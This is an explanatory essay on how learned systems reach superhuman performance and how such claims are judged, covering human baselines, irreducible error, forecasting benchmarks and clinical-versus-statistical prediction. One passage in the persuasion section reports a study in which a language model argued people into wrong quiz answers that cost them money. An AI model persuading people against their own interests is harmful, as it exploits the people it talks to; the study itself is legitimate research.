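# Sources and limits of superhuman performance in learned systems

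## How learned systems acquire skill and what can be asked of them

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data or from its own trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots are everyday examples. Some learned systems now do better than the best people at their task, which is usually called superhuman performance. A claim of superhuman performance can be checked if it means that the system scored better than a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions. A system can be superhuman at one task and worse than an ordinary adult at a closely related one, so judging such a claim takes some knowledge of how the system acquired its skill.

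### Training, testing and use

Particle physicists need to tell electrons from protons by the energy each leaves in a detector's sensors. The interactions inside the detector are too complex for anyone to write down a rule, but a simulator can produce any number of examples with the right answer attached. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, use this case to introduce the parts of a learned system. The training data are lists of sensor readings, each with a label of 0 for an electron or 1 for a proton. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a list of readings into a single number. A loss measures how far that number is from the label. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the training data.

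Suppose electrons are labelled 0 and protons 1, and the model returns 0.1 and 0.4 for two electrons and 0.7 for a proton. If the loss is the squared gap between output and label, the three losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, and their average is about 0.087. After some adjustment to its parameters, the model returns 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9, and the average falls to about 0.018. No one supplied a rule for recognising protons. Whatever rule the model now follows is in its parameters, and if the model is large, nobody may be able to work out the rule by examining them.

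A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new cases, because a flexible enough model can fit the accidents of its examples. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases as a test set and measure the loss there. The test loss is usually higher than the training loss, and a large gap indicates overfitting, a failure to carry over to new cases. The test set must not influence any design decision, so developers who want to compare versions of a model during development need a separate validation set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends.

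In use, the system meets cases that nobody has labelled. In the physics example, these come from the real detector, which the simulator never matches perfectly. This difference between the cases in training and the cases in use is called a distribution shift. It can make the classifier less accurate, but Duarte and colleagues consider it a more serious problem if the physicists also measured the error rate on simulated particles, because that rate no longer describes how the classifier performs on real ones.

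### Three ways of learning

The detector is an example of labelled prediction, which researchers call supervised learning. It needs past cases labelled with answers. The simulator's labels are correct by construction, but a hospital's labels may come from a later biopsy or only from the opinion of whichever doctor looked at the scan.

Imitation trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, on records that pair situations with the actions an expert took. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that these records contain no reward, so the only sign that an action is good is that the expert chose it. In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program, Neurogammon, along these lines. He played 400 games against himself and trained the program to choose the move he had made in each position. Neurogammon won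 the first Computer Olympiad in 1989 and played about as well as an intermediate human player.

In its simplest form, imitation is supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the training loss measures error only in situations the expert got into, while a program acting for itself faces situations that depend on its own earlier actions. If a car trained on a good driver's records drifts slightly towards the verge, it soon faces a view of the road that isn't in those records. A policy with a small error on the expert's situations can therefore make large errors when it acts on its own.

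A reinforcement learning system learns from numerical rewards instead of an expert's answers. It tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. The update rule can be very simple. In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a noughts-and-crosses player out of 304 matchboxes, one for each layout of the board. After every game, they made the moves it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost.

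*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for getting a mug into the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The robot is trained to maximise its expected return, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, writes as J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. This is the sum of the rewards r at each step t, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, averaged over everything that might happen.

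As a hypothetical example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for getting a mug to the sink intact and a penalty of 50 for breaking it, with a discount of 0.9 per step. A hasty policy finishes in two steps and breaks one mug in ten, so its expected return is (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) × 0.9², or about 3.2. A careful policy takes five steps and breaks one mug in a hundred, for an expected return of about 5.6, so training should favour the careful policy. If the penalty is only 5, the expected returns rise to about 6.9 for the hasty policy and 5.8 for the careful one, and the same training method on the same robot produces the policy that breaks more mugs.

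Many current systems combine the methods. According to Dharna and colleagues, the large models behind chatbots first learn to predict vast amounts of internet text, then acquire particular skills, such as mathematics and programming, through reinforcement learning.

### Expected performance

All these methods optimise an average, and nearly every claim that a system beats people is also about an average. Duarte and colleagues define the risk of a model as its expected loss, R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]. Here f is the model, x the input, y the right answer, L the loss, and E the average over a distribution, which describes how often each kind of case occurs. In practice nobody knows this distribution, so developers minimise the average loss over a sample of cases instead. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces all of present-day machine learning to that substitution.

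Average accuracy depends on the mix of cases. In a hypothetical insurance office, a system classifies 98% of routine claims correctly but only 70% of unusual ones, while experienced clerks classify 95% and 85% correctly.

| Share of unusual claims | System correct | Clerks correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| 40% | 86.8% | 91.0% |

The system is more accurate than the clerks on the first mix and less accurate on the second, though neither has changed. The clerks become more accurate once more than one claim in six is unusual. The result also depends on how mistakes are scored. If a mistake on an unusual claim counts ten times as much as one on a routine claim, then even on the first mix the system's mistakes average about 0.32 units per claim and the clerks' about 0.20. The system would still be more accurate on that mix, but the clerks would do the job better by this measure.

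The choice of score can even determine which answer counts as best. Suppose 80 of every 100 released prisoners with identical records offend again, and a forecaster has to give one number for all of them. If the loss is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is 0.8, which has an average loss of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 1. If the score counts only right and wrong predictions, it is best to predict a new offence every time and be wrong in 20 of every 100 cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, proves more generally that once the organisers of a contest have fixed the data, the population and the score, the best prediction for a case depends only on how often each outcome occurred among cases with the same data. Recht calls this metrical determinism and argues that it makes statistical rules more accurate than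 human intuition "almost by definition", so long as the future resembles the past.

People have long objected to applying such averages to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that an offender from a group with an 80% reoffending rate does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because that person either will or will not, for reasons in their own life. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors by arguing that if every patient is unique, past patients cannot guide a doctor's judgement any more than a statistician's. Hill's answer defeats the general objection, since experience is also a kind of counting. But a system with an expected score of 95% may still be wrong every time about one recognisable kind of case, and the average is of little use to people whose cases are of that kind.

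### From Meehl to AlphaGo

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared people with formulas on these terms in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In Recht's reconstruction, Meehl restricted the comparison to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would offend again if released. The clinician and the formula had to use the same information, and both were judged by their record over many cases. Some of the formulas simply counted favourable facts. The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in all of the roughly 20 studies then available, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

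Meehl's formulas drew on files of past cases. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* a draughts program that could generate the games it learned from. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach with a weighted sum of 16 board features chosen from a list of 38. The weights were its parameters. One copy of the program, Alpha, compared the score of the current position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer. The opposing copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during the game and took over Alpha's when Alpha won. Learning from games against a copy is now called self-play. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who had programmed it.

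Go took computers more than half a century longer, because it has so many possible moves and its positions are so hard to evaluate. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which learned from the games of human experts and then from self-play. It beat the European champion five games to none, a result many had expected to be at least a decade away. In 2016 it also beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

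As of December 2026, learned systems are proving famous theorems but still have only a modest effect on the work of most offices. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

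### What to ask of a claim, in order

Someone judging a claim that a system outperforms people can ask six questions about it. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Compared with whom? Samuel's program overtook its author, yet fairly good amateurs who played it during an early series of games found it "tricky but beatable". After a thorough overhaul, Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still rated it below the masters. "Better than a human" was true of one man and false of the people whom most readers would have had in mind.

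2. Why should it be better? An advantage has to come from somewhere: more practice than a lifetime allows, steadier judgement, an automatic check on every answer. Sometimes the design of a comparison rules a source out. In the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the formula never had more information than the clinician and usually had less, so its advantage must lie in how it combined the facts. If nobody can name a plausible source, the measurement itself deserves a second look.

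3. What did its training leave out? For the detector, physicists can list what the simulator produced. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, the Max Planck Institute essay observes, evaluators neither know nor control what the training data contained. They can't be sure which situations are missing, or whether the test questions were in there all along.

4. What may change after training? Recht notes that technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly because accuracy decays, while a medical risk formula may stay in service for decades after losing its value within a few years.

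5. What did training reward? Samuel had to tell the draughts program by hand that having more pieces than the opponent is good. With the sign of that one term reversed, Samuel wrote, the program would learn to play "give-away" draughts, and would get better and better at it.

6. Does the test resemble the work? According to the Max Planck Institute essay, the ranking of models on one set of test cases tends to hold on another, at least for the image classifiers of the 2010s, but their accuracy figures do not, even when the two sets are similar. A test can therefore be a sound guide to which of two systems to buy and a poor guide to whether either will outdo the staff, because that comparison depends on the figure itself.

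## Choosing the people to compare with and finding how much room lies above them

A claim of superhuman performance needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of the people in the comparison. For example, an insurance company could make the testable claim that its system makes fewer mistakes on a random 500 of last year's cases than the average of 20 clerks with at least five years' experience. The clerks would have ten minutes per case, their usual software and a bonus for accuracy. Changing the clerks, the time limit or the sample would change the claim, and might change whether it is true.

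### Which people, and under what conditions

A system should be compared with the average practitioner when that is who the customer would otherwise get. A claim that it exceeds human ability requires comparison with the best individual, or with the best team if people normally do the work in teams. Suppose three doctors each reach the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. A system that is right in 85% of cases is more accurate than each doctor but less accurate than the three voting together. Real doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so a real team gains less from voting.

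The best individual is hard to identify from a short test, and the top score exaggerates how good that person is. Suppose twelve people would each get 80% of a certain kind of question right in the long run. If they all take a test of 20 such questions, the top score will average about 93% by luck alone. Only a second test or a long public record can correct this.

The number of tasks also limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. If a system answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and people answer 80 of another 100, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 5.4 points, so the five-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions on each side, the standard error falls to 1.7 points.

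People's scores depend heavily on the conditions of the test, and few developers report those conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for participants. The researchers then tested people on 960 questions from ten of the benchmarks. Participants who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards answered 66.9% correctly, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first group and only 6 beat the second.

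Even the more generous condition held people back on some questions. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, participants in *HumanVQA* never averaged more than 60.6%, while the benchmark's creators published a human accuracy of 98.95%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used only 96 of the V* questions and cut the answers to two options. Their participants also could not zoom in on the fixed-size images, so some details may have been too small to see. The researchers recommend the read-first, unlimited-time condition as a standard reference, but say it is not a ceiling on human performance.

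A reader can't detect such problems from a single percentage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what developers should report about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they could use, and any important differences between their test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why.

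### Two contests with the strongest players

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the identity of an opposing piece only when it fights one of their own. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) tested their program Ataraxos, which had learned by self-play, against Pim Niemeijer. He has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Niemeijer played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, so that he could rest and prepare between games. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

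Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, which is a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. Niemeijer could have earned $3,000 and earned $1,300, so he had some financial reason to try, though a professional might want more.

A simple test of the result is to ignore the draws and calculate how often a player would do this well against an equally good opponent. If each of the 16 decisive games is a coin toss, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely sequences of results. Ataraxos wins every game in one sequence and all but one game in 16 others, so the chance of 15 or more wins is 17/65,536, or about 1 in 3,900.

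This calculation assumes that the games were independent, but they weren't. Niemeijer could study each game and change his plan for the next, so his chances in each game depended on what he had learned from the earlier ones. If he tried only three really different plans, the series is closer to three trials than to 16 as evidence of how well Ataraxos plays against a new plan. Sokota and colleagues give the same warning about their own figure. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos, since only the human could adapt. This handicap makes the margin more impressive, even though the probability is unreliable.

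The length of a series matters for the same reason. Suppose an opponent has a 2% chance of discovering a program's weakness in any one game. The opponent will find it within 20 games about a third of the time, and within 250 games almost always. Twenty games against one person can show that the program is stronger at first, but may not reveal a weakness that takes months to find. Sokota and colleagues added some variety of opponents by letting visitors to the 2025 world championship play Ataraxos, which won 38 of the 40 games.

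A longer test used Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) kept a fixed version of their agent on the game's public ladder for two months, with opponents chosen by the site's matchmaker. The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community considers the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, who shared the highest rating any human reached in that period, by 32 to 18. Those two records include 15 games played after the two months.

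The agent won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, or 73.8%. The standard error is √(0.738 × 0.262/256), or about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 68 to 79%. Against shimatetsu the agent won 64%, with an interval of about 51 to 77%, so the evidence that it is better than that player is much weaker. Both intervals assume that the games are independent. Mithraaaa had 256 games in which to look for a weakness and lost most of them, which is better evidence against an easily found weakness than a 20-game series can give.

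The claim that the agent is better than everyone on the ladder is less certain than the claim about Mithraaaa. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, using the Elo system, which raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss. They tried three settings for how much older games count, and the agent came first at all three. They then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the days. Another player matched or overtook the agent in 0.3% of the resamples at the setting that gives older games the most weight, 6% at the middle setting, and 25% at the setting that counts only about the last ten games.

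The result also comes from a fast game. Players can move every half second, and the agent needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop. People might do better against it with a minute per move, and anyone making a claim about strategy in general would have to test that.

### Twelve accountants

Accountancy has no world champion, so a researcher has to recruit a sample of accountants and write the tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by the company Mercor of 12 licensed accountants in the United States. They averaged about five and a half years' experience, though Barton calls them junior. Each of the four tasks imitated closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountant had to find the right numbers in a set of files, do the calculations and deliver a table.

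The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Other leading models also scored at or near 100%. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

The low human score partly reflects the tasks, which their designers originally intended to defeat AI models. The designers added requirements that were easy to miss and that built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from previous months. Barton says that the tasks tested what models are best at, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and that the results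 do not mean accountants are replaceable.

The tasks were also simplified from Mercor's full accounting benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5 scores 54.5% and the best model 61.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Models therefore outscore accountants by 100% to 37% on the four simplified tasks, but this is weak evidence of how they compare on the harder ones.

These averages give credit for partly correct work, which may be useless to an employer who needs a correct set of accounts. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the leading model met 56.4% of the grading criteria on a typical attempt, but no model completely solved more than 21.5% of the tasks, even with eight tries at each. An employer who worries about rare disasters needs still more evidence. A system that fails 14% of the time would get through 20 independent attempts without a failure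 about 5% of the time. The 20 attempts in the accountants study give less assurance than 20 independent ones would, because they covered only four tasks.

Barton puts the cost of each grading criterion met at $0.21 for Claude Opus 5 and $10.35 for the accountants, based on the median US accountant's wage. Part of the difference comes from the accountants' low scores. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost per criterion would have been roughly $3.80, still about 18 times the model's. These figures exclude the cost of checking the work and correcting mistakes.

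Barton works for Mercor, which sells expert-made data and tests to AI developers and published the study on its own website. Mercor gains if developers conclude that they need harder tests, so someone else should repeat the study with more accountants and with tasks chosen from ordinary work. Barton is open about most of the study's limits, and the difference between 37% and 100% is too large for the small sample alone to explain. But it is doubtful that results from these four tasks apply to accountancy as a whole.

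### How much better than people anything could be

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible with the available information. In yes-or-no prediction, it has an exact definition. Let x be everything the forecaster knows about a case, and p(x) the proportion of cases with the same x in which the event happens. The best policy is to predict whichever outcome is more common, and it is wrong in a proportion min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) of those cases. The lowest possible error rate is the average of this over all cases:

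R* = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))]

Statisticians call R* the irreducible error, or the Bayes error. The headroom is the best people's error rate minus R*.

Some games have no irreducible error, because the rules and the position contain everything a player needs. In noughts and crosses, an adult who knows the game can always avoid losing, so the headroom is zero. In draughts, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so the ceiling is known exactly. Human champions are below it, because they sometimes lose. Nobody has solved chess, but the ceiling must be far above human play, because the best programs have ratings more than 800 points above the strongest humans. In the Elo system, a player who is 800 points weaker has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)), or about 1%.

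By contrast, some error is unavoidable in predicting a person's future. For the released prisoners in the earlier example, of whom 80 in every 100 offend again, R* is 20%, however much computing power the forecaster has. If the best parole officers are wrong 23% of the time, the headroom is three percentage points. An error rate of 5% on the same information would be impossible, so a claim of one would most likely mean that the system's data included facts from after the release.

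More information can lower R*, the lowest error rate possible given what the forecaster knows. Suppose the forecaster also learns which prisoners have a job waiting for them. Of the 75 without a job, 72 offend again, and of the 25 with one, 8 do. The best policy now is to predict that those without a job will offend again and those with one will not. It makes 3 mistakes in the first group and 8 in the second, so R* falls from 20% to 11%.

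A chaotic system such as the weather follows fixed laws, but tiny errors in measuring its present state grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose these errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a hundredfold. That takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 doublings, which is 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add another 3.3 doublings, or about a week. Each further week would require another tenfold improvement, so extending the limit far becomes extremely difficult.

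### Are people already near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real-world tasks resemble chess. They think forecasting and persuasion have high irreducible error, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters worked in teams with simple automated tools.

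Forecasting is hard to use as a test of this because nobody can observe p(x), the true probability, for a one-off event such as an election. As the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), a forecaster's score depends on the difficulty of the questions, so it is only meaningful when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. The usual human baseline is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

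In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with superiority.

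But its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates statistically to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares constantly improving systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

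The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by having a team of professional forecasters answer questions in the same season as the AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that they did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
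| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Either team could still be ahead by several points, because a gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6.5 to +6. Wilson also reports that four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system, and that a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so the result depends on which AI systems are compared as well as which people.

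Other observers rate the systems somewhat higher. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reversed an earlier opinion that AI was not close to the best human forecasters, and noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the agents. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, Alexander (2026) wrote that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. Alexander regards conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open test.

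So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held. AI has caught up with the best people, and nobody has shown it to be clearly ahead. Another result fits their argument. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price for many questions, and Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the site, human or AI, could improve on it. None did so reliably after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because 500 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 25 winners by luck alone. If nobody can beat the price, it may be close to the best forecast that public information allows, though the tests could have missed a small advantage.

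The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to take a quiz, with rewards for correct answers, while a human or an AI model tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. The model was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When it argued for the wrong one, it lowered the quiz takers' earnings, a small example of persuading people to act against their own interests. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants in an online study, while the prediction was about trained people. A test against experienced salespeople or negotiators, with more than a quiz bonus at stake, would come closer to settling whether the prediction is right.

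The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a ceiling depends on the information and computation available, and AI can change both. In a game, more computation is enough. Ataraxos played better when it searched further ahead, though each move took longer. In forecasting, a person has time to read only a small part of the relevant information. A system that reads far more of it has a larger x (the information it predicts from), so its irreducible error may be lower.

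Some evidence suggests that people leave useful information unused. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested its system on questions from busy prediction markets. The system did worse than the market price, but a combination of the two did better than the price alone. A worse forecaster can help when its errors are unrelated to the market's. Let p be the true probability of an event and f the forecast. The expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², and only the second term, the excess, is avoidable. Suppose the market's excess averages 0.010 and the system's 0.015, and their errors are unrelated and average zero. A forecast that gives the market 60% of the weight and the system 40% has an average excess of 0.6² × 0.010 + 0.4² × 0.015 = 0.006. No combination could have improved on a market with zero excess, so the market in that study was below the ceiling.

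This shows that some headroom existed, but not that it was large. The next few seasons of direct comparison with professionals should help show how much. If the AI team's score rises well above zero and keeps climbing, there was plenty of room above the best human forecasters. If it stays near zero while the same models keep improving at mathematics and programming, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling.

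## How a system trained on human judgements can beat the people who made them

Experts often judge less accurately than the available information allows, because they don't treat the same facts the same way every time. A doctor who grades the same scan twice, a few months apart, may give two different grades. A program that has learned the doctor's usual practice will give the same grade both times. That consistency can make the program more accurate than the doctor, even though it learned only from the doctor's judgements.

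### Bias, noise and irreducible error

Suppose a teacher predicts pupils' exam marks from their coursework. Let t be the best prediction that anyone could make from that coursework. The teacher predicts t + b + e, where b is bias, the average error in one direction, and e is noise, the scatter in predictions for equivalent pupils. The actual mark is t + u, where u covers everything the coursework could not reveal, such as an illness on the day. If e and u are unrelated and both average zero, then

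expected squared error = b² + σₑ² + σᵤ²

where σₑ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of e and u. The last term is the irreducible error.

If the teacher is 3 marks too generous on average and the noise in the predictions is 4 marks, the reducible error is 3² + 4² = 25. Suppose the school fits a formula to several hundred of the teacher's predictions, without looking at any exam results. The noise is unrelated to the coursework, so it nearly averages out, and the formula captures only the teacher's average rule. Its reducible error is 3² = 9.

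The improvement looks smaller once the irreducible part is included. If that part is 39, the teacher's total is 64 and the formula's is 48, so the typical error falls only from 8 marks to about 6.9. The formula's predictions are still 3 marks too high. The school would have to compare them with real exam results to discover this, and could then subtract 3 marks from every prediction.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

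Psychologists use the word "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a formula fitted to that judge's own decisions. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe it as correcting for the inconsistency with which people use information. Researchers in this field measure accuracy by the correlation r between judgements and outcomes, and split it as follows:

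r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the available facts. Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's decisions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them, and it measures the judge's consistency. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C measures whatever the judge gets right that no weighted sum captures. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ.

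For example, a judge might have G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.6 and Rₛ = 0.8. If C is 0.08, the average value given by Kaufmann and colleagues, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.47, and the model's is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The model gains 0.11 from consistency but loses 0.04 because it can't reproduce the judge's intuition. With a C of 0.3, the judge would be slightly more accurate than the model.

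*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to predicting runners' marathon times, and compared judges with linear models trained on their judgements. The model was more accurate than the judge on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts includes zero. Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws raised the estimated gain to 0.23, though on a smaller set of studies.

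These results support the mechanism, but they are weak evidence that a model of an expert will beat that expert by a useful margin. They also suggest that intuition adds little in most of these tasks. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) divide a person's judgements into random scatter, a weighted sum of the facts, and a consistent remainder that presumably contains any intuition. They report that studies consistently find only the weighted sum to be related to outcomes.

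### Formulas against experts

A formula can predict outcomes without copying a judge. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

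Accounts differ on how the prison psychiatrists compared with this count. Recht describes 1,000 prisoners and two psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and when they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. The count's predictions were right 86% of the time for success and 51% for failure. Grove and Meehl correct the number of prisoners to 3,000 and describe three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

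Counting the facts works even though some must matter more than others. Dawes and colleagues explain that two weighted sums of the same facts usually give similar results if each fact counts in the right direction in both. A prisoner with many past convictions probably also has other unfavourable facts on file, so a mistake in one weight changes the total very little.

People are often better at noticing facts than at combining them. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then incurable, pathologists rated slides of patients' tissue on nine features and on overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. In another study that Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers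 classified 74% of the firms correctly, and a formula classified 82% correctly.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest review of such comparisons, and it found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl report that, of its 136 studies of health and human behaviour, the formula was clearly better in 64, about equal to the clinicians in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly" meant a difference at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The clinicians' training and experience had little effect on the results.

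The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they give no reason to reserve a particular type of problem for clinicians. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. The 64 near-ties mean that a buyer will often get a formula that is only about as accurate as the staff, though it will cost less.

### Why scoring by averages favours the formula

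Recht's proof that statistical rules win almost by definition starts by grouping together all cases with the same recorded data. Let q be the proportion of a group in which the event happens, and S(p, y) the score for predicting p when the outcome is y. Anyone who gives the whole group the same prediction p gets an average score of

q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

The only fact about the group in this expression is q, so once S is fixed, the best prediction depends on nothing else.

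Suppose 70 of every 100 loan applicants with identical records repay. A rule that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70 times. A loan officer knows that about 30 will default and predicts default for 30 of them, but can't tell from the records which 30 will. The officer is right about 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 times, 12 fewer than the rule, because any distinction the officer draws between identical cases is noise.

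The "almost" is necessary because the proof concerns the best possible rule, which nobody can identify until all the outcomes are known. A real formula uses an estimate of q from past cases, and if those cases are few or atypical, an experienced person may do better. So the 136 studies are still needed as evidence, even though the proof is sound.

Recht's argument holds only if the future resembles the past, there are only a few possible outcomes, and the data are machine-readable. It also takes the score as given, although a score can leave out much of what matters to the person concerned.

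The best-known objection comes from Meehl himself. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula predicts that he will go this Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, which has no record of the injury. Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things. He replied that "always the actuary will have the final word", because someone should still count how often clinicians are right when they overrule the formula.

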